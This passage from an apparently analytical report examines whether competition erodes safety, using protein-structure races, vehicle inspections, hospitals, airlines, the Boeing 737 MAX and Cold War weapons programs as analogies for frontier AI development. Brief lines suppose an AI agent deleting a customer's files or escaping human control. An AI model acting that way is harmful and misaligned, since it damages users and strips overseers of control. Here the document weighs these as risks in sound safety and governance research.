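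Controlling for the size of the structure, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the quality gap between promising and unpromising proteins by only about a tenth, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because promising proteins are harder to work on. Hill and Stein also compared ordinary laboratories with publicly funded consortia, which aim to map many proteins and care less about publishing first. The two groups produced work of similar quality on unpromising proteins, but quality fell faster in the ordinary laboratories as proteins became more promising. The difference implies that competition lowers the quality of the most promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and speeds up work on them by more than four months.

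This is the closest these studies come to observing low race intensity, because the consortia do the same kind of work but have less to gain from being first. But the consortia also publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, and choose simpler proteins on average.

When Hill and Stein directly compared protein structures that had been in a race with those that had not, quality was almost the same. They attribute this to scientists responding to the rivals they fear, whereas the archive records only the rivals who actually appeared. They therefore compared human proteins with others, because human proteins are of more medical interest and so more likely to attract competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the estimates imply that this much extra competition lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations.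 That is plausible only if human proteins are not lower in quality for some other reason. Greater complexity does not appear to be such a reason, since human proteins were, if anything, slightly simpler than the rest.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a hypothetical project seemed. Scientists who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. The survey measured intentions, but the random assignment rules out differences between projects as an explanation. It is also rare evidence that a single change in perceived competition affects both speed and checking, in ways that resemble releasing earlier and testing less.

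Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This repeated work was the main cost of the haste, at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion from 1971 on. A developer that releases a dangerous AI system too early, however, may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

### Lenient vehicle inspections

Many governments license private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that fails a car may lose the customer. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations in New York State, where the government fixes the price. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. The average pass rate was 93%, so each additional rival led a station to pass about one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

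The effect is small, but several details suggest that competition causes it. It was absent at stations that test only their own organization's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. It appeared for cars built before 2001, whose tests are easier to manipulate, but not for newer cars. New stations, which had yet to win customers, responded to rivals more strongly than established ones.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. About half of these markets have only one firm. Across more than 15 million inspections, the chance of passing at existing firms rose by nearly 10 percentage points when the government let in a new competitor. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose by about 5 points from 90%, so stations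 rejected half as many polluting cars. Air pollution rose by about 20%.

Most of the damage came when a market went from one firm to two, and further rivals added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had plenty of competition. They conclude that only a single firm per market would solve the problem. If AI development works the same way, a merger that leaves four developers instead of five might change almost nothing, even if competition is the main reason developers cut tests.

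Pass rates in Chile also began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, apparently because the existing firms wanted a reputation for easy tests. As with the protein structures, expecting a rival was enough to lower quality. When two firms share a fixed number of drivers, they gain nothing overall by being lenient, and each risks losing its license, but the firms still failed to settle on honest testing.

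### Hospitals and airlines

Competition improved quality in English hospitals. In 2006, a National Health Service reform gave patients a choice of hospital, while a national tariff fixed the price of most treatments. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared how outcomes changed at hospitals with many potential rivals and at hospitals with few. After the reform, death rates fell more at hospitals with many potential rivals. Patients also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

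Prices were fixed, as in New York's garages, so hospitals too had to compete on quality. The cases differ because patients want to survive, whereas drivers want a certificate. One objection to the hospital result is that the study measures quality by deaths among heart attack patients, who seldom choose where the ambulance takes them. Competition could have saved these patients only by improving hospitals generally, for instance through better management.

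Airlines are a less clear case. The United States began letting airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, and many people feared that price wars would lead them to skimp on maintenance. Accident rates continued their long decline, but aircraft and training were also improving, so the decline can't show that competition was harmless.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that among 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, and the link was strongest for smaller carriers. If competition reduces profits, it could therefore reduce safety too. However, the government's safety rules remained in place after deregulation and limited how much an airline could save by neglecting safety.

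### When competition lowers quality

Four conditions help to explain why the results differ.

| | Can buyers judge quality? | Who bears the harm? | Does being first pay? | Is there an outside minimum standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures (lower quality) | Yes, after publication | Mostly later researchers | Yes | Weak |
| Vehicle inspections (lower quality) | They want leniency | The public | Little | Yes, but easy to evade |
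| English hospitals (higher quality) | Partly | Patients | Little | Yes |
| US airlines (no clear fall in safety) | Poorly, except after crashes | Passengers and the airline | Little | Yes, and strict |
| Frontier AI | Usefulness yes, hidden dangers no | Customers and the public | Disputed | Weak |

Buyers soon notice if a coding agent breaks their software, but not if its developer did too little testing for hidden dangers. Competition therefore mainly rewards developers for testing whether their products work reliably.

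Chile's vehicle inspections show why it matters who bears the harm. New competitors made stations more lenient about brakes and other safety equipment as well as about emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no rise in traffic accidents. Accidents have many other causes, so the study could have missed a small effect. They suggest that drivers learned about the faults anyway and either repaired them or drove more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to care about their own exhaust fumes. AI can cause both kinds of harm. An agent that deletes a customer's files hurts the customer, while an agent that escapes human control could hurt people who aren't customers. Gan's model includes this second kind of harm as a hazard externality.

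The rewards for being first need not be enormous to affect quality. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) estimates that teams that lose a race to publish a protein structure receive 21% fewer citations. That partial loss was enough to make scientists hurry. The size of the advantage of being first in AI is disputed, but even a modest one could have the same effect.

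Carlsmith's example of drug companies fits the last column, but an outside standard works only if it is hard to evade. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. In the United States, no regulator has to approve a frontier AI model before its release, and developers largely design their own safety tests and decide whether they have passed, which gives them more discretion than the garages that test cars have.

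These comparisons are most useful for understanding decisions about testing and release dates. Garages and laboratories don't make decisions much like giving an AI agent more autonomy or pausing development, so evidence on those has to come from elsewhere.

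## What does the Boeing 737 MAX show about competition and safety decisions?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software that pilots knew little about pushed the nose down while they tried to pull it up. Boeing had developed the MAX to compete with a new aircraft from Airbus, its only large rival. The case involves decisions about how much an automated system may do by itself and whether to stop after a disaster, which vehicle inspectors and structural biologists seldom face.

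The main source is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Transportation Committee. Over 18 months, the committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducted two dozen interviews. Staff of its Democratic majority wrote the report, which is highly critical of Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but quotes extensively from Boeing's own emails.

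### From the A320neo to the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. At first Boeing played down the threat. In January 2011 James Albaugh, the head of its airliner division, told employees that Boeing would probably not put new engines on the 737. He favored an entirely new small aircraft, which might arrive towards the end of the decade.

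That spring, according to a press account cited by the committee, the head of American Airlines phoned the head of Boeing to warn that the airline was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos. It also agreed to buy 200 from Boeing, half of them a re-engined 737, the 737 MAX, which Boeing did not launch until August.

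An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. Boeing's executives also feared losing sales to Airbus during the years a new design would take.

This is the strongest evidence in the Boeing case that rivalry changed a decision. Boeing had stated a preference but reversed it within seven months, after Airbus won over one of its most loyal customers. But putting new engines on an old aircraft isn't reckless in itself, and Airbus had just done the same.

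### How MCAS worked

The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits low to the ground. The previous generation's engines had only 17 inches of ground clearance, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. In this position they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high, which could lead to a stall, a dangerous loss of lift. In one test maneuver, the controls also didn't feel as smooth as regulations require.

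Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Sensors on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, which is roughly the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. When the measured angle was too high, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. If a faulty sensor kept giving a high reading, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, as it did more than 20 times on the flight that crashed in Indonesia.

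The original version of MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not redo its analysis of what would happen if the system failed.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had not rated a false activation as dangerous enough to require a backup, because it expected pilots to correct the problem. Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA.

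Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for an Air Force refueling tanker.

| | Air Force tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors in use | At least two | One |
| Activation | Once | Repeated |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Carry out an emergency procedure |

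Boeing therefore knew how to build in more protection. In December 2015 one of its engineers asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor. The committee attributes the reliance on a single sensor to faulty assumptions, which it lists separately from the pressure to compete with Airbus. That pressure helps explain why the MAX needed MCAS more than it explains why MCAS relied on one sensor.

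### Five decisions and their links to Airbus

**Simulator training.** Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without flight simulator training, and this goal affected the design. In 2013 managers rejected a backup speed indicator, already used on Boeing's 787, because of its cost and because it might make simulator training necessary. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to let it omit a modern system that helps pilots prioritize warnings. In 2016 the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it estimated would take about two hours.

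Boeing advertised cheap training as a selling point. An airline that had to retrain its pilots anyway would have had less reason to choose the MAX over the A320neo. The link between cheap training and competition from Airbus is plausible but indirect, since airlines would have wanted cheap training even without a new Airbus plane.

In December 2011, five months after American Airlines' order, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX for Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The timing suggests that the threat of losing another customer to Airbus strengthened Southwest's bargaining position, but doesn't prove it. The discount was also modest for each aircraft, at about 7 or 8% of the $12 million to $15 million that the credit-rating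 agency Moody's estimated Boeing made on each MAX.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that presenting it as new would have a "greater certification and training impact". In March 2016, hours after managers approved a more powerful MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

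Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name, and its chief executive said the manual was meant to contain only what pilots needed. The reasons the employees gave in 2013 were cost, certification and training. These relate to competition with Airbus only through the wish to keep training cheap.

The committee says Boeing set an aggressive schedule for the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from one kind of electronics testing to save money.

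AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes this. The MAX took five years to develop, longer than any other Boeing aircraft based on an earlier model, and the wait for its engines left plenty of time to redesign the rest. Boeing was also making record profits. Even so, Boeing could have feared losing customers, and its staff could have been under pressure. Whistleblowers told the Senate Commerce Committee of "relentless" schedule pressure on MAX production staff. They also described schedule pressure on the 787 and undue pressure at the engine maker GE Aviation, so competition from the A320neo can't have been the only cause.

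By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and certain Boeing employees checked the company's work on the FAA's behalf. In a survey of these employees that year, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure". At least four of the employees who did these checks knew about the ten-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

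The FAA's decision to give certification duties to Boeing's own employees has the weakest link to competition with Airbus. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls this kind of delegation "nearly universal in manufacturing". Competition could help explain why these employees felt under pressure, but not why the FAA relied on them.

### Flying on after the first crash

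The decision most like refusing to pause AI development came after the crash in Indonesia. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA said it did not have the data to justify a grounding.

In January 2019 Boeing still argued that the MCAS changes required only printed training material, the lowest level of training. On March 1 the FAA warned that printed material might not be enough. The second crash came nine days later. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

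The FAA's estimate covered the whole life of the fleet, so the risk in any one month may have seemed small enough to accept while Boeing prepared the fix. But a grounding would be expensive immediately. Southwest later reportedly lost $67,000 a day for each grounded MAX. These costs would have discouraged a pause even if Airbus had had no rival aircraft, although the A320neo gave Boeing another reason to fear a grounding. The FAA also decided to let the aircraft fly, and it was not competing with Airbus.

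### Other explanations

Airbus faced the same competition, but the A320neo has had no comparable failure, so competition alone was not enough to cause one. The two companies were in different positions, however. Airbus had launched its aircraft almost nine months earlier and had just won a large order from a loyal Boeing customer, so Boeing probably had more to lose by waiting. The A320 was also a newer design than the 737 and stood higher off the ground, which left more room for large engines.

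Many critics blame Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker. Current and former employees told the committee that cost and schedule gradually came to matter more than engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who moved from McDonnell Douglas to become Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had intended Boeing to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Between 2013 and 2019 Boeing spent $60.5 billion on dividends and share buybacks, about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft.

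Boeing could therefore have paid for more testing and a second sensor. But money alone could not have produced a new aircraft as quickly as a re-engined one, so the merger explains Boeing's attitude to costs better than it explains the sudden change of plan in 2011. The merger also removed a competitor, so if it harmed Boeing's safety culture, the harm followed a fall in the number of rivals.

Problems on the 787 also suggest that Boeing's weaknesses predated its competition with the A320neo. Boeing began developing the 787 years before Airbus launched the A320neo. Regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires. Accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and inadequate FAA oversight, much as the committee later did for the MAX.

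In January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for 20 days and found further manufacturing lapses.

Boeing was not racing to match a new Airbus model at that time, but the two companies were still competing for orders and deliveries. Airbus delivered 7,043 aircraft between 2015 and 2024, while Boeing delivered 5,312. The door plug case therefore shows that serious lapses can happen without a race to launch a new product, but not that they can happen without competition. In June 2018, before the crashes, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory, warned that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. Boeing continued to increase production.

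Competition is thus a good explanation for Boeing's decision to re-engine the 737, a fairly good one for the training goal and the Southwest clause, and a poor one for the single sensor, the delegation and the delay in grounding the plane. Several of the later decisions followed from the first. One advantage of the old design was that pilots already knew how to fly it, which gave Boeing a reason to avoid new training and therefore to play down MCAS.

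Competition may have led to all of these decisions without directly influencing each one. Easing the rivalry with Airbus in 2011 might have prevented most of them. By 2016, Boeing had built the aircraft and promised airlines that their pilots wouldn't need simulator training, so easing it then would probably have changed little.

### A two-company market and AI

MCAS resembles an AI agent in that it acted without approval and Boeing relied on people to correct its mistakes. The pilots had seconds to do so and didn't know what the system was. A developer makes a similar assumption if it gives its agents more autonomy because users can always intervene. It can test that assumption by measuring how quickly users notice errors.

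Unlike American frontier AI developers, Boeing needed a regulator's approval. But the FAA's oversight failed, partly because the agency depended on Boeing for information. The FAA's own draft review after the first crash found no breach of its rules. A regulator that relied on AI developers for information about their models could have the same weakness.

However, aviation has stronger checks on unsafe decisions than AI does. Crashes are visible, investigators can usually find the cause, and foreign authorities can ground an aircraft even if its home regulator hesitates. The MAX crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, nearly three times the $7 billion it had supposedly saved by not designing a new aircraft. The prospect of such losses did not deter Boeing, presumably because it underestimated the danger. AI developers would have even less reason to be cautious when nobody can trace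 the harm to a particular model.

AI developers may find it easier than Boeing did to reverse a series of risky decisions. An aircraft maker keeps a design for decades, while AI developers release new models every few months and can restore a test or restrict an agent in the next version. If competition eased, they could therefore change course sooner, unless customers had come to depend on the riskier choices, as airlines did on pilots not needing simulator training.

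## Did the Cold War arms race lead to corner-cutting across nuclear and missile programs?

The United States and the Soviet Union competed in several dangerous technologies at once, whereas Boeing and Airbus were competing over one kind of aircraft. Between the late 1940s and the late 1960s, both countries built long-range missiles, designed nuclear warheads to fit them and made plutonium for the warheads. The United States also kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. People in all these programs took serious risks to save time or stay ready for war, as one would expect if rivalry were a common cause. But some of the most important nuclear safety measures date from the height of the race, and several risky practices continued after it ended.

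### The R-16 explosion

In 1960 Soviet engineers were preparing to test the R-16, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* describes as an answer to the American Atlas. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, and Mikhail Yangel, the missile's chief designer, hoped to present Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev with a successful launch by November 7, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*, Yangel sent the first missile to the launch site in September although many technical problems remained.

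On October 24, exhausted workers were still repairing the fueled missile on the pad, with about 250 people close by. After a series of errors, including a wrong switch setting, the second-stage engine fired and the missile exploded. Nedelin and nearly 100 others died. Draining the fuel before the repairs would have been safer, but would probably have meant missing the anniversary.

Rivalry with the United States explains why Soviet leaders wanted the missile soon, but it doesn't explain the November 7 deadline. The Soviet rocket designer Boris Chertok, cited in Smithsonian Magazine, wrote that the work was ahead of schedule, with a first launch due in July 1961, until Nedelin moved the date up. A launch a few weeks after the anniversary would have countered the Atlas just as well.

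### Atlas, Titan and Thor

The US Air Force used to finish and test a weapon before mass-producing it. For its first ballistic missiles, General Bernard Schriever had his staff and contractors do research, testing, production, base construction and crew training at the same time, with the goal of having a working ICBM by 1960. This method became known as concurrency. *Assured Access*, a history of American space launch, quotes his description of it as "moving ahead with everything and everybody, altogether and all at once".

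Schriever's organization took its biggest risks with the Thor, a shorter-range missile for bases in Britain. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Thor's testing in *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960). Engineers normally begin with captive tests, clamping a complete missile to a stand and firing its engines. GAO found that the Air Force had planned, on a "maximum risk" basis, to start flights two months after the first captive test. The Air Force then moved the flights seven months earlier, while the test stands fell ten months behind schedule, so flights began 16 months before captive tests.

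The first four Thors failed, and only six of the first 18 were complete successes. By the spring of 1958, engineers had traced most of the failures to the pumps that feed fuel to the engine. Schriever chose to keep flying with the old pumps to collect data on other parts of the missile. The first Thor arrived at a British base that September.

The US Army was developing a similar missile, the Jupiter, and in late 1957 the Pentagon gave both missiles the same deployment schedule. The Army captive-tested every Jupiter before flying it. When the same pumps caused trouble, the Army suspended flights for about three months and had no more pump failures. The GAO concluded that the Air Force could have avoided two of its pump failures without delaying its program.

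Both services faced the same Soviet threat and competed with each other for the mission. The contrast between them shows how much room the race left for caution. Part of the Thor's testing gap came from a dispute unrelated to the race, in which the Air Force and its contractor spent months arguing over who would pay for the test stands.

The Atlas also entered service with serious faults. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the fifth Atlas in a row exploded six months before the missile's scheduled operational date. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Operational Readiness* recounts that the first missiles went on alert in October 1959, but the program did not meet Schriever's demand for five successful launches in a row until August 1961. Atlas and Titan missiles remained unreliable throughout their service. Three exploded within a year at one base in New Mexico, and another exploded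 in Oklahoma in May 1964. The explosions convinced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara to retire the whole first generation of ICBMs sooner than planned.

Still, it is hard to call concurrency simply reckless. Most of the losses were of missiles and money, and the Snark and the Navaho, two earlier missiles that the Air Force had developed step by step, ran an average of five years late. Neufeld's (1990) history of the program quotes an investigation that concluded that "concurrency has saved a great deal of time" and was justified.

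Neufeld's account also shows that when the race intensified after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States changed its missile spending and orders more than the Air Force changed its testing. Eisenhower's administration had cut missile budgets and restricted contractors' overtime in 1956 and 1957, and it reversed the cuts as fears of a "missile gap" spread after the launch. But Schriever had already adopted concurrency by 1955, and the Thor had started flying in January 1957, before it was ready.

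### The warhead on Polaris

After Sputnik, the Navy moved up the deployment of Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, from 1963 to 1960. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, designed its warhead, the W47. *Warhead politics*, a thesis on Livermore's history, describes how Livermore and the older Los Alamos laboratory had essentially the same mission but adopted different strategies. Livermore's designers were therefore competing with Los Alamos as well as with the Soviet Union.

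A nuclear weapon contains ordinary high explosive, which a fire or a crash can set off. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonating this explosive at any single point causes no significant nuclear explosion. Livermore had not established that the W47 warhead was one-point safe when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear tests in late 1958. Because Livermore could not test a new design, it put a neutron-absorbing wire inside the core and added a motor to pull the wire out when the weapon was armed. The wire became brittle in storage, and if it broke or jammed, the warhead would not work.

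Military Wiki, a volunteer-written reference, reports that the manufacturer made 300 early W47 warheads between April and June 1960 and that the military retired all of them that June. It adds that in 1966 the military thought 75% of the warheads of one later version were defective. The United States had sent submarines on patrol with warheads that might mostly have failed.

The deadline for Polaris came from the race, but Livermore sacrificed reliability to make the warhead safer. The suspension of tests, a partial truce, also contributed to the problem. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), by three Livermore scientists, notes that seven new designs entered the stockpile during the suspension. After tests resumed in 1961, the laboratories realized that four of the 24 designs then in service had problems that only further tests could resolve. Miller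 and colleagues were arguing against new limits on testing, so they had reason to stress these failures. But their account illustrates a real weakness of the truce, which stopped the tests but not the deployments that depended on them. As with the rule on safety spending in Gan's model, restricting one choice did not make the others safer.

### Plutonium and waste at Mayak

The Mayak complex in the Ural Mountains made the plutonium for the first Soviet atomic bomb, tested in August 1949. Until then only the United States had the bomb, and Joseph Stalin demanded that his scientists catch up as fast as possible. From 1949 to 1951, Mayak's managers poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, where people downstream got their drinking water.

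Mayak later stored its most radioactive waste in steel tanks. One tank's cooling failed, and its waste dried out and exploded on September 29, 1957, with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own city was secret. The authorities evacuated about 10,000 people from the contaminated area, but many had to wait months or longer to be moved.

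Haste to match the United States is a good explanation for the dumping in the river but a weaker one for the explosion. By 1957 the Soviet Union had had nuclear weapons for eight years, and the immediate causes of the explosion were a neglected cooling system and faulty instruments. However, production still took priority over repairs, and producing more plutonium allowed the Soviet Union to build more weapons.

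Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) compares Mayak with Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State. Brown estimates that each released about 200 million curies of radioactivity into its surroundings over four decades, a total comparable to that of the Chernobyl accident. In December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine so that the Air Force could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Because the two plants belonged to opposite political systems, their similar records suggest a common cause. That could be the arms race, but it could also be secrecy, since neither plant had an independent regulator.

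### Bombers on airborne alert

The United States feared that a surprise attack could destroy its bombers on the ground. So from the start of the 1960s, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept about a dozen B-52s armed with hydrogen bombs in the air at all times. The bombers had to refuel in flight, and crews flew missions of about 24 hours.

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven airmen. The high explosive in two of the plane's four bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over fields and the village, and the Navy took almost three months to recover another bomb from the sea. On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out on a B-52 near Thule Air Base in Greenland after a crew member put foam cushions near a heating vent. One of the seven men on board died, and the high explosive in all four bombs detonated when the plane hit the sea ice. Neither accident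 caused a nuclear explosion.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan shows that the outcome at Thule could have been even worse. The B-52 was there to watch over a radar station that would warn of a Soviet missile attack. If the station lost contact, the crew could report whether bombs had destroyed it or its communications had merely failed. But if the plane had crashed into the station and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders in the United States would have seen what they expected to see at the start of a war, so a flight meant to prevent false alarms could have caused one. Sagan also found that SAC had not told civilian officials about this mission.

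Of all these practices, airborne alert was the most closely connected to rivalry, since its only purpose was to ensure that bombers would survive a Soviet attack. Other responses were possible, though, as the Soviet Union had good reason to fear an American first strike but never kept armed bombers in the air continuously.

### Safety measures adopted during the race

The United States adopted many nuclear safeguards in the 1960s, which suggests that competition did not generally crowd out safety. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A weapon with a PAL will not arm unless someone enters a code. Members of Congress had visited European bases and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs with very few American guards. The locks addressed this danger within the alliance. Rivalry with the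 Soviet Union neither prompted nor prevented them, but it did limit how widely they were used. Military commanders worried that a lock could delay a retaliatory strike, and the Navy's submarine missiles had no PALs throughout the Cold War.

The Air Force also reconsidered the Minuteman, the solid-fueled ICBM that replaced the Atlas. The redacted *Fletcher Committee Report* (2016) lists correspondence from late 1961 about equipment changes that a Minuteman "Flexibility and Safety Study Group" had recommended. The first Minutemen went on alert less than a year later, during the Cuban missile crisis.

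One safety decision reduced military readiness in a crisis. During the suspension of nuclear tests, scientists discovered that their earlier tests had not covered the worst case for the B28, a new hydrogen bomb, and that the bomb might not be one-point safe. Miller and colleagues report that production and delivery slowed drastically and that SAC put missions in Europe on hold "at a time of high international tension". The laboratories then switched production to a safer design. This was close to a pause in the middle of a race, made when nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would make a similar sacrifice.

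In 1968 the U.S. government set a numerical standard for one-point safety. If a weapon's high explosive detonates at any one point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of explosive must be below one in a million (Kidder, 1991, *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*).

Airborne alert ended the same year, the day after the Thule crash. McNamara had tried to end it after Palomares, but SAC and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, and they settled on fewer flights. It ended in 1968 both because of the crash and because the United States now had so many missiles in silos and submarines that it no longer needed bombers in the air to be sure of retaliating. The rivalry had not eased, since the Soviet Union was rapidly building more missiles.

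### Secrecy and outside oversight

Secrecy made it easier to repeat mistakes. The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not acknowledge the Mayak explosion until 1989. News of the R-16 disaster reached the West within two months, according to The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion*, but five years later American intelligence was still piecing together what had happened.

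The two governments kept these secrets partly because they were rivals, so secrecy may be one way rivalry caused harm. But officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. The Air Force refused to show the GAO its internal reviews of the missile program, claiming that the records were "privileged", and the GAO noted that the reason was not military security. The refusal shielded the Thor's managers from Congress, and would have been just as useful to them without a Soviet rival.

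### What changed when the rivalry eased

Relations improved in the 1970s. The two governments agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could start a war, and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting the number of missiles. The safety of American warheads did not improve at the same time. Kidder graded the weapons then in the stockpile or leaving it according to three features: electrical isolation that stops stray currents from firing the detonators, an explosive that resists fire and impact, and a plutonium core that survives burning jet fuel. Grouping Kidder's grades by the year in which each weapon entered service gives this picture:

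| Entered service | A or B (at least the first two features) | C+, C or C− (partial protection) | D (none of the features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–1976 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1977–1990 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

All six weapons that entered service from 1970 to 1976, when relations were improving, earned a D. The better grades came mostly in the 1980s, when the rivalry had intensified again. Full electrical isolation first appeared in 1977, and every earlier warhead used the more sensitive explosive. Technical progress is therefore a simpler explanation for the later improvements than decisions made in the calmer years, though some may reflect those decisions because a warhead takes years to design.

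The end of the Cold War had clearer effects. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off ground alert and announced the withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, Kidder had pointed out that German reunification and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had cast doubt on whether such weapons were useful. Retiring them along with other old types would leave no weapon in the stockpile with a grade below C. The arsenal became safer because the United States faced a weaker rival and no longer needed its most dangerous weapons.

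Both countries still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes. On the Trident, the submarine missile that eventually succeeded Polaris, up to eight warheads surround a rocket motor whose propellant can detonate, and the warheads contain the more sensitive explosive. After an expert panel raised the problem, the Navy began attaching the warheads only once the missile was inside the submarine. Kidder estimated that 10 to 20 nuclear tests would be enough to develop safer warheads for both Trident and Minuteman. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and its Trident warheads still use the more sensitive explosive. Some Minuteman missiles received A-grade warheads from another missile that was retired in 2005.

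Less rivalry could also mean less attention and less money. In August 2007, an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours. A Pentagon task force blamed a long decline in the Air Force's attention to nuclear work since the Cold War. In Russia, economic collapse left guards at nuclear sites unpaid in the 1990s. Prosecutors there found that Mayak had again released large amounts of radioactive waste into the Techa between 2001 and 2004. The race for plutonium was over by then, but cost was still a sufficient reason to dump the waste.

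### Sharing safety technology with a rival

The United States sometimes helped the Soviet Union with nuclear safety before relations improved. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech describing permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. He did so partly so that the Soviet Union would learn about them and develop its own. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too.

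In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares US decisions about the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia to explain why the United States has sometimes shared nuclear safety and security technology with rivals and sometimes refused. Ding argues that the decision depends partly on the technology. A government can explain the basic idea of a lock in a speech without revealing how its own weapons work. More complex systems depend on practical knowledge that engineers must teach in person. Teaching it without giving away secrets requires trust, which usually comes from earlier cooperation between scientists.

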